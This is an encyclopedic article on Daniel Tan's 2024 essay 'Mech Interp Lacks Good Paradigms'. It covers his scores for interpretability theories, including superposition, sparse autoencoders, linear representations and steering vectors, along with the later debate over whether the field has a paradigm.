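# Daniel Tan's essay "Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms"

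## The essay and the ideas it judged (July 2024)

*Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* is an essay by Daniel Tan about mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Tan posted it on 18 July 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish informal work. He took the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who used it for the framework of concepts, methods and standard problems that a scientific field shares. Tan reviewed the main theories in mechanistic interpretability, rated several of them out of five, and judged that none yet served as a paradigm for the field.

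The essay is milder than its title. Tan warned at the top that he had written it quickly, as an exercise in sharing unpolished thoughts, and that he was no expert on some of the subjects he touched. He closed by saying that incomplete paradigms are still useful. Tan was a junior researcher in the field he was criticising, and had entered AI safety through it, as many do, because its experiments need little computing power and give results fast. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (December 2024), he recalled how fully he had committed himself that year to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into readable parts. He had worked on a viewer for SAE-based circuits at a hackathon, and on extending the approach in a training programme under Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher. In the July essay he wrote that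 he was quite confident the theory behind SAEs was essentially correct, but he doubted that anyone had enough evidence to treat it as settled.

### The theories on the table

All of these theories concern the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, but it is much harder to work out what they represent.

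Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, rewrote the transformer's arithmetic in an equivalent form that people can follow more easily. Each layer reads from a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, and adds its own output back into that sum. Because the layers only add to the stream, one can multiply out the network's equations into separate paths from input token to output. For a model with a single layer of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, the result is

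$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right)$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors back into predictions. The first term uses only the current token, so it can capture little more than which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one attention head $h$ and has two separable parts. The attention pattern $A^h$, which comes from the head's "query-key" circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. The "output-value" circuit in the brackets determines how attending to a token affects the prediction. The algebra is exact apart from some simplifications, but Elhage and Nanda's team worked it through only for models with at most two layers. Those models also lacked MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers in ordinary transformers. GPT-3, the team's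 example of a large model, has 96 layers of each kind.

Multiplying out the matrices does not show what the vectors mean. For that, researchers usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, writes the activation as the sum $x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2} + \ldots$, where $x_{f_i}$ is the strength of feature $f_i$ and $W_{f_i}$ is its fixed direction. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Networks might also be expected to represent features this way because most of their computation is linear, and a neuron can read a feature in one step if an earlier layer stored it as a direction.

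The weak point is the definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in the 2022 paper and were satisfied with none. The first, any function of the input, counts "cat plus car" as a feature. The second, a concept that people understand, excludes anything a network might discover before its makers do, such as an unknown chemical structure that matters for protein folding. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

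Real neurons seldom work this way. Many respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. The theory of superposition would explain this. It holds that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot each have their own neuron. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Using these directions causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, few are active at the same time and interference stays low.

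Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a network small enough to draw. It compresses five features $x$ into two dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then reconstructs them as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon each direction has an overlap of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so the ReLU removes the negative interference and a negative bias $b$ can reduce the rest. This established that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

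### Sparse autoencoders and the mood of 2024

If superposition is right, the natural next step is to undo it: find the many sparse features behind a dense vector. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. The version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic takes an activation $a$ of $D$ numbers and describes it with a dictionary of $F$ entries, where $F$ is much larger than $D$. The encoder computes a strength $s_i$ for each entry, which is zero when the entry is inactive:

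$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot a + c_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction against which the encoder compares the activation, and $c_i$ is an offset.

The decoder has a second direction $d_i$ for each entry. It rebuilds the activation by adding these up, each weighted by its strength, to a fixed vector $b$:

$$\hat{a} = b + s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \ldots + s_F d_F$$

Training adjusts all these directions and offsets to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations:

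$$\text{loss} = |a - \hat{a}|^2 + \lambda \left( s_1 |d_1| + s_2 |d_2| + \ldots + s_F |d_F| \right)$$

The first part of this loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most strengths to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its decoder direction because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $s_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to match. Anthropic's researchers call the dictionary entries "features". "Latents" is a more neutral term because it leaves open whether an entry matches anything the model uses.

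Researchers usually summarise an SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A score of 100% means a perfect copy, and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. Lowering L0 generally lowers explained variance, because a description with fewer active latents loses more detail. Neither number measures whether the latents are meaningful.

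*Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, was the reason SAEs had so much attention when Tan wrote. Eight months earlier, the same team had reported readable features in a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, L0 was below 300 and the explained variance was at least 65%. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the next and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

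Among the latents that did work, one responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the SAE had seen only text in training. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception. The team cautioned against reading much into the existence of such latents, since a model can know about lies without lying. It also said that it had no gold standard for judging a dictionary and used the training loss as a stand-in. It stated that the approach rests on the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, and that an SAE is the natural tool if one believes them. Tan's essay is largely about whether to believe them.

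In the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Chris Olah of the company's interpretability team wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. Progress since then had been so good that he now set out five further hurdles, and he was optimistic, partly because researchers could work on them in parallel. One concerned interference weights, the spurious connections that superposition creates between unrelated features. The problem persisted, and in 2025 Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread still thought it might determine whether anyone can analyse a whole network at once.

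Olah was optimistic but made large concessions. He noted that an SAE with 13 million resolved features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, yet Claude had also learned about the city's small coffee shops. He inferred that there were at least a hundred times more features to find, and that most might be too rare for anyone ever to resolve. He also acknowledged that the 2022 definition of a linear representation had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale linearly. Only the second really mattered to him, and he doubted that even the revised definition would last. He added that imperfect theories can still be productive, a view Tan also expressed the same month. The two differed over how far the recent success of SAEs had settled the question of superposition.

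### Why the field would need a paradigm

Tan's argument starts from a common motivation for mechanistic interpretability, the hope that it will lead to a general theory of deep learning that engineers could use to build safer models. He thought this hope had some early support, and credited work on linear representations with inspiring steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and circuit breakers, a technique that disrupts the internal states behind harmful outputs. But he held that a general theory would require a paradigm, and he gave two reasons why data alone would not be enough.

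One problem is that many hypotheses fit the same data. Without shared assumptions about which variables matter, reasonable researchers can reach incompatible conclusions, shaped by what they happened to study before. Tan compared this to an ancient sage predicting the future from the stars.

The other is that researchers may lack the concepts to recognise what a feature represents. Tan borrowed an example from Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, in which a network has a feature that tracks the entropy of a physical system, and the person studying it has never heard of entropy. The feature becomes more active when the system warms up and also when two separate gases mix. It represents a single quantity, but the person would probably conclude that it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things.

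Tan's other illustration, from neuroscience, was what he called a famous thought experiment about applying brain-research methods to a microprocessor. Versions of the idea had circulated as thought experiments, but Jonas and Kording (2017) carried it out on a simulated chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, whose wiring another team had reconstructed from microscope images. The simulation tracked all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the right answer.

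The most telling test copied the lesion study, in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see what stops working. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. Those 186 were not specific to the game they stopped, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game. A naive researcher might still conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors followed the brightness of the latest pixel on screen, though they had no direct link to it. A statistical search for the main patterns across the chip correctly picked out its clock and read-write signal, but this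 explained little about how the chip processes information.

Tan wrote that such techniques completely fail to reveal the underlying structure, which somewhat overstates the study's findings. Jonas and Kording recovered real structure, some of it accurate, and attributed part of the failure to the experiment. They wrote that lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Tan also equated lesions with activation patching, which is a loose comparison. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another, often with a closely matched input, and this provides some of the control the chip study lacked. Tan's main point still holds, and Jonas and Kording made it themselves. They wrote that better theories would have helped, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could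 have looked for them.

### Tan's criteria and Kuhn's

Kuhn used "paradigm" in two senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Broadly, it means everything a scientific community is jointly committed to: theories, values, instruments, techniques, even metaphysics. More narrowly, it means an exemplar, a particular achievement such as Newton's *Principia* that scientists treat as a model. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for a good solution. Before a field has one, rival schools put much of their energy into arguing over fundamentals. People who call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" mean that it is in this condition. The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey rejected the label in 2025 in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*.

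From Kuhn's book Tan drew three tests for a paradigm:

- **Good epistemics.** There is strong reason to believe it, because it explains existing data very well or because other accepted claims strongly imply it.
- **Generality.** It holds accurately across cases that look quite different, as Newton's account of gravity covers both planets and thrown objects.
- **Open-endedness.** Other researchers can easily build on it, whether through practical applications or through experiments that test its premises. Tan noted that this takes a minimum of rigour.

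The list is Tan's own distillation, not one Kuhn set out. The closest thing in Kuhn's writing is a 1977 list of five criteria for choosing between scientific theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Tan's tests cover most of these but leave out simplicity. Kuhn denied that his criteria could settle a choice, since scientists can disagree about what satisfies each one, how well, and how much it should count. Marks out of five are open to the same disagreements.

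Tan departs further from Kuhn on the role of agreement. For Kuhn, an achievement becomes a paradigm when a community adopts it as a model, and it need not be true. His examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions, which belong to an astronomy that put the Earth at the centre. Ptolemy's work would do poorly today on Tan's test of epistemics. Tan was asking whether a theory deserves to guide the field, which is a stricter question than whether it already does. A theory as popular as superposition was in July 2024 could therefore pass Kuhn's test and still fail Tan's.

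## The scores, and the case against superposition and sparse autoencoders as a paradigm

Tan gave four theories marks out of five for epistemics, generality and open-endedness:

| Theory | Epistemics | Generality | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformers | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Singular learning theory | 5 | 3 | 3 |

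He left two other approaches unscored. Computational mechanics studies how a network represents its uncertainty about the hidden process behind the text it reads, and Tan felt he did not know the work well enough to judge it. The polytope idea treats many-sided shapes in activation space, instead of single directions, as the basic units of representation. Tan described it as a very young trend and planned to write about it separately.

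Tan gave the mathematical framework 14.5 out of 15 and called it a great paradigm, but found it insufficient because of its level of description, which none of his three criteria measure. The framework describes a model completely, as multiplications of very large matrices. Tan compared this to describing an organism by its chemistry. The chemistry underlies everything the organism does, but a biologist can't tell from it whether the organism has goals.

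Tan deducted the half mark for gaps he considered minor. Elhage and his co-authors had described one-layer attention-only transformers as collections of "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Tan called this incorrect, crediting the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the available tokens, so a third token can draw attention away from A and weaken the prediction. The framework also omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that affects how confident a model is. Tan's full marks for generality seem generous, since the team had left out the MLP layers.

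Singular learning theory is the mathematics of models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Tan gave it the 5 for its theorems. He scored it lower on other criteria because the largest study he knew of used transformers with one or two layers, and because the theory mainly predicts sudden changes during training, while most interpretability researchers want to explain a finished model. He asked readers to be very sceptical of these scores.

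### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis scored worst. Tan found the theoretical case for it hand-wavy because, although networks compute mostly with linear operations, they also contain nonlinear ones, and nobody had worked out where linearity should break down. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so a direction that works near a model's usual activations may fail further away.

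He also suspected that some of the evidence was an illusion, and cited his own research on steering vectors. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used 40 datasets of two-option questions, each about one trait or behaviour, such as sycophancy. For every question $x$ in a training set $D$, they recorded the model's activation $a$ at the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_+$, and at the other answer, $y_-$. The steering vector is the average difference:

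$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\left[a(x,y_+) - a(x,y_-)\right]$$

They then added $\lambda v$ to the activations while the model answered new questions, with $\lambda$ running from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how strongly the model favoured $y_+$ over $y_-$ at each value of $\lambda$, then fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the "steerability". A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is meant to encourage.

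Earlier studies had mostly reported averages. Tan's team looked at individual questions in two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, and found that steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the team had balanced these in the training data. These trivial differences explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Tan's remark in the essay that steering vectors quite commonly encode "completely spurious factors" is somewhat stronger than these results support.

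Other results in the study were more favourable to the hypothesis. If a model represents a behaviour as one direction everywhere, the same vector should still work when the prompt changes. Steerability under altered prompts tracked steerability under the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy in the other (a correlation of 0.77).

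Tan and colleagues could not say why steering failed in some cases. The dataset might be poor, the model might treat the behaviour as several separate ones, or the behaviour might have no linear representation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) later linked success to activation differences that point in similar directions across examples, and to clean separation between the two sets of activations. One would expect this if some behaviours lack a single direction, but it does not rule out bad data.

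Tan gave a 2 for open-endedness because of this ambiguity. Researchers cite the hypothesis as the explanation when they find a linear representation, but they learn little when they fail to find one. Tan wanted a theory that predicts which things a network will represent linearly. His example was OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a simple linear representation of the board only once they described the squares as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

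Tan gave generality a 2 partly because "feature" has no definition. If features are whatever a model represents as directions, no counterexample is possible, because anything without a direction doesn't count as a feature. Tan also thought that clear exceptions existed. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the best known. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two small language models, represent the days of the week in order around a circle. They called a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no shift or rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or that are never active together. The weekday circle scored well on approximate versions of this test.

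To see whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues posed 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31, Llama 3 8B solved 29, and GPT-2 solved only 8, although it has the circle too. In the two better models, they replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

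The circle counts against the strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is one-dimensional. It is compatible with a looser version, because the circle lies in a flat plane and an activation can still be a sum of contributions from many such planes. Engels and colleagues rejected only the strict version, and they proposed a form of superposition that allows for multidimensional features. That July, Olah also gave up the strict version. Tan's score of 2 is fair for the strict version but harsh for the looser one.

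The circle records the month in the question, but later work suggests that the model does not count around it to find the answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" with ordinary addition, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result from month questions into plain sums, the model output the predicted total, or oddly that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

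Engels and colleagues had also suggested that points between two days might stand for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this by moving an activation halfway towards the next or previous day. The time that Llama-3.1-8B predicted for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large shift outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by more than an hour. They concluded that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to sit in a ring.

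### What polysemantic neurons and toy models prove

Tan gave superposition higher marks. He found its assumption of many sparse features reasonable, and compared the network to an airline that overbooks its flights because the passengers rarely all turn up. He thought the theory, if it holds, suggests plenty of further work, and guessed that whole circuits, as well as features, might share space in this way. His 4 for generality is odd next to the 2 for linear representations, since superposition assumes that features are directions, though he said the 4 was conditional on the theory being true.

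Finally, Tan gave the evidence a 3. Most of it is polysemantic neurons, which researchers find in every kind of model. Lawrence Chan writes in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. But superposition is one of several explanations for such neurons, and Tan relied on Chan's account of the others.

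A network might have fewer features than neurons and still not give each feature its own neuron. Suppose that a small network has to multiply two numbers. One natural way uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

Its neurons then respond to $x+y$ and $x-y$. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find neurons that respond to both and call them polysemantic, although there are only two quantities and nothing is compressed. A network may also merge features that usually occur together, or training may stop at a solution that is good enough but untidy. Some features may not be directions. In one image classifier, scaling up a layer's activations without changing their direction changed the label from "cougar" to "fire screen". At the extreme, a network may memorise data in something like a binary code, with no meaningful features.

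Chan had no example of any of these in a real model where superposition could be ruled out, and he thought superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity we see. His alternatives also explain the messier cases better than they explain neurons that respond to plainly unrelated things. Tan asked only that researchers keep testing the theory, and the alternatives are a reason to do so.

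Tan also shared the doubts of Elhage and colleagues about how far their toy models apply to real networks. Real data may not satisfy the models' assumptions, and a deep transformer may behave differently from a tiny ReLU network. The tidiest toy results assume that features are equally important, equally sparse, and occur independently. Elhage's team expected real networks to break these conditions, and had no comprehensive theory of what happens then. Chan suspected that the toy model is also flawed because it penalizes any positive interference, while a real network can presumably ignore small amounts. He pointed out that SAEs that round weak activations down to zero perform better than those that do not, as one would expect if he were right, although the researchers who built them interpreted the result differently.

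### What sparse autoencoders might be finding

The remaining evidence was the success of SAEs, and Tan was most sceptical of this. He was not impressed that some latents make sense to people, because researchers can pick out the best ones or look only where they expect to find something. He referred readers to a section called "Rigor", but the published essay has no such section, so he only sketches what a proper evaluation would involve.

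He objected in more detail that an SAE might work by clustering similar activations, without finding the variables that the network computes with. His example, which he credited to the interpretability researcher Jake Mendel, is a model that describes animals by leg length and tail length. The printed version mistakenly gives both snakes and dogs short legs and long tails, which makes them indistinguishable. The example works if dogs have long legs and short tails. Each animal can then be written as (leg, tail), with 1 for long and 0 for short, and we can assume that all three are equally common.

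An SAE could rebuild these activations perfectly in two ways. It could have one latent for legs and one for tails, matching the model's own variables, or it could have one latent per animal. With decoder directions of length 1 and the decoder's fixed vector $b$ at zero, the total activation is as follows:

| Animal | (leg, tail) | Leg and tail latents | One latent per animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
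| Giraffe | (1, 1) | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean activation sum | | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Mean L0 | | 1.33 | 1 |

Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the animal latents. These latents look easy to interpret, but they misdescribe the model. The snake latent points exactly along the tail axis, yet it is inactive for the giraffe, which also has a long tail. Someone who studied this SAE would find "snake", "giraffe" and "dog", and might never learn that the model's features are legs and tails. The example is simplified, and a well-chosen $b$ would nearly close the gap in activation sums. It shows how an SAE can go wrong, but not how often this happens.

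Lucius Bushnaq had earlier made the same point with a larger example. Another commenter had argued that if an SAE has 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and half of them are interpretable, then the model must hold eight times as many features as dimensions. Bushnaq replied with an imaginary transformer that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty draw from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find "giraffe" and "elephant", and a bigger one would find "fat giraffe". An observer might conclude that the model had squeezed thousands of animals into a small space, when it was using only fifty variables. Setting those variables by hand to describe a unicorn would produce a unicorn, even if the model had never been trained on one. Bushnaq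 argued more generally that good variables combine freely and are often all active at once, so a method that rewards sparsity will tend to miss them.

A reply in the same discussion accepted this for the animal drawer but not for language models. The drawer has one task, while a language model has a vast number and does roughly one of them on any given input. The height of an animal and the mood of a Latin verb hardly ever matter in the same sentence, so variables that are dense within one task are still sparse across all text. The model can therefore reuse the same dimensions for different tasks, which is superposition. The SAE also has to fit every task into a limited dictionary, and may not have room to replace fifty shared variables with a thousand specific animals. The table shows this on a small scale, since an SAE with only two latents would have to use them for legs and tails.

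I find the reply convincing about why language models would need superposition.

It is weaker as a defence of SAEs, because it requires the dictionary to be small relative to the number of tasks, and researchers kept building larger dictionaries.

Another participant described a preliminary test of whether SAEs only pick up patterns in the text. This researcher and two collaborators trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and on a version of it with random weights. If the latents only reflected the text, the random network should have produced similar ones. Most of the random network's latents had no visible pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to single tokens. However, according to another comment in the thread, automated interpretability scores were similar with and without the random weights, possibly because single-token latents are easy to explain.

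### Structure that superposition leaves out

Mendel made a broader objection in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. He asked whether someone could rebuild a working activation space using only the latent descriptions from a perfect SAE, one with no reconstruction error and an accurate description of every latent. If superposition fully explained the space, they could put the features in almost any nearly perpendicular directions, perhaps adjusting for which ones occur together. But the weekdays are arranged in calendar order, and two-dimensional maps of SAE latents show rich patterns of related concepts, so the positions evidently carry information. Providing the decoder matrix would supply that information but wouldn't help anyone understand it.

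Mendel also explained how SAEs could succeed even if superposition were the wrong description. If the distance between two sentences in a space matched their difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie near those about other boats and near those about other blue things. An SAE would find these clusters, but they would only be a consequence of how the space is organised. He thought the field might end up with a patchwork of special explanations that either added to superposition or replaced it, and he gave replacement a substantial probability.

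Part of the structure he pointed to now has an explanation within superposition. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. Unlike the features in the standard toy model, words have realistic correlations. Interference between them can then help, because "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, and a network that places the two close together can use one to reconstruct the other. With 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the months formed a circle, and related words formed clusters when the network was small or when training penalised large weights.

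This supports Tan's worry that the original toy models left out something important about real data, and it weakens Mendel's case that ordered circles need a new theory. But it comes from another toy model, so the cause in language models could be different. The practical difficulty for SAEs also remains. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that an SAE can represent a curved concept with a compact group of latents that together span it, or divide it among many latents that each cover a small region. In the second case, a researcher who reads the latents one at a time could easily miss the larger shape.

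### The research Tan proposed

Tan turned his doubts into a list of projects. Most generally, he asked for "killer applications", uses of existing theories that measurably improve safety. He conceded that his tone was probably too pedantic for practical researchers, who might reasonably care more about results than rigour. For the mathematical framework, he wanted work connecting circuits to descriptions that people can understand, and asked whether the separate paths through a transformer might be in superposition. For linear representations, he wanted further clear counterexamples like the weekday circle, and ideally a classification of which concepts are linear and why.

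Tan asked what besides features might be in superposition, such as attention heads or entire circuits. He also wanted direct tests of other explanations for the success of SAEs. His most concrete proposal was to test whether clustering methods such as k-means, which assigns each data point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, would match SAEs in the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error. Researchers later made this comparison.

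## Replies to the essay and the dispute over whether the field has a paradigm (2024–2025)

In the summer of 2024, Tan raised his doubts again under another LessWrong essay, which argued that networks may not represent everything as linear features. The essay described "tacit" representation, in which a system acts on information without storing it explicitly. Tan commented that the goals of AI agents might be represented this way, which would make them much harder to find.

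Tan also wrote that the failures in his steering study had made him more inclined to think that some concepts have no linear representation. He called the inference far from rigorous, and his paper had left other explanations open. He added that researchers could not use existing methods to tell whether the linear representation hypothesis was false or was true but with features that make no sense to people. He agreed that whether features are linear and whether people can understand them are independent questions. A network could have linear features that nobody understands, or understandable features represented in a more complicated way.

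The author's reply offered a better test of the strong hypothesis than steering. If the hypothesis is true, there should be one set of true features, and a large, well-tuned SAE should converge on it, perhaps with a visible jump in performance at the right size. The author knew of nobody who had found this, even in toy models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later made the same complaint that training bigger SAEs on one model only gives more, finer-grained features. Still, the author admired the science behind SAEs because the toy models had given a theoretical reason to expect that something like an SAE would recover interesting representations, and it did. This is a fair answer to Tan's complaint about theories that only explain things in hindsight.

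### Tan changes direction

On 30 December 2024, Tan announced that he was leaving mechanistic interpretability for what he called "prosaic interpretability", which builds an understanding of models from experiments without starting from a theory of neural networks. His examples included Owain Evans's research on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A".

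Tan wanted answers to high-level questions, such as what a model believes or wants, and thought that mechanistic interpretability had produced few. He thought the most interesting circuit found in a language model was still the one for indirect object identification, which completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He argued that if the field worked well, it should already have mapped many interesting circuits in open models with 7 billion parameters. He had found little in his own search for the circuits behind refusals in Gemma-2b, a small Google model. In July he had called incomplete paradigms useful, but he now described the best ones as "at best incomplete and at worst actively misleading".

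Tan wrote that his own findings weren't very good and had not influenced his views much, so the post is better evidence of what he wanted to work on than of whether superposition is true. He blamed his slow progress partly on poor self-management, a lack of mentorship and, above all, low motivation. The timing frustrated him because he thought the field was about to get interesting. He remained excited about automating interpretability and training models to be interpretable.

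Several readers disliked the new name. One pointed out that the studies Tan admired establish general rules about models' inputs and outputs while hardly examining the internals, and that they are often powerful for that reason. Tan conceded that "model internals" was a misnomer but wanted to keep the word "interpretability" because the aims were similar. The concession matters because a science of behaviour cannot supply the theory of internals that he had found missing in July.

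Another reader thought mechanistic interpretability would clearly be the best approach if powerful AI were a long way off, but doubted that it could scale in time without rapid automation. Tan agreed that this was the crux. Logan Riggs, another researcher, had told him that more capable AI would make ambitious interpretability possible soon enough, but Tan was unconvinced, given the field's record of disappointment. He wanted people already automating interpretability to continue, but advised those not heavily invested in the field against investing more. A commenter replied that when nobody knows what will work, it makes sense to pursue a portfolio of approaches, with automated interpretability as an important part.

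Another suggestion was to search directly for high-level things such as goals. Tan liked this work and had considered joining it, but he worried that goals may be spread across a model's weights with no clean representation. He also worried that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property, imposes the researcher's concepts on the model.

In January 2025 Tan began working with Evans. Tan has since posted about emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, and about inoculation prompting, which means instructing a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. His posts in 2026 cover model personas, honesty training and whether alignment training survives later pressure. An April 2025 post on representation engineering is the closest to his earlier research on steering.

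### A paradigm in crisis

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), Lee Sharkey, then at Goodfire, argued instead that the field has always had a paradigm, which it took from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of minds as networks of simple units. This paradigm includes the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can spread across many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons.

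Interpretability also shares methods with neuroscience. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that activate a neuron most, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with the visual system in 1959. They disable parts of a network, as neuroscientists disable parts of a brain by cooling or burning them. The two fields also have similar standards for a good result. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

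Sharkey divided the field's history into "waves", smaller paradigms within this larger one. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people then doubted that neural networks contained any understandable structure, so finding some was enough for a paper. Polysemantic neurons brought this wave to a crisis, although neuroscientists had known of similar cells for years. The second wave began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition, and SAEs soon became its main tool. By 2025 Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis too. He saw disappointing SAE test results published earlier that year as the last straw.

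Sharkey's list of unsolved problems overlaps heavily with Tan's and Mendel's: the missing definition of a feature, multidimensional features, and the unexplained arrangement of features. Small SAE dictionaries miss features, while the latents in large ones are often combinations of other latents. As a dictionary grows, a broad latent may split into several narrow ones. In "feature absorption", a general latent stays inactive on some inputs where it should respond, because a more specific latent activates instead. He inferred that sparsity is probably the wrong thing to optimise.

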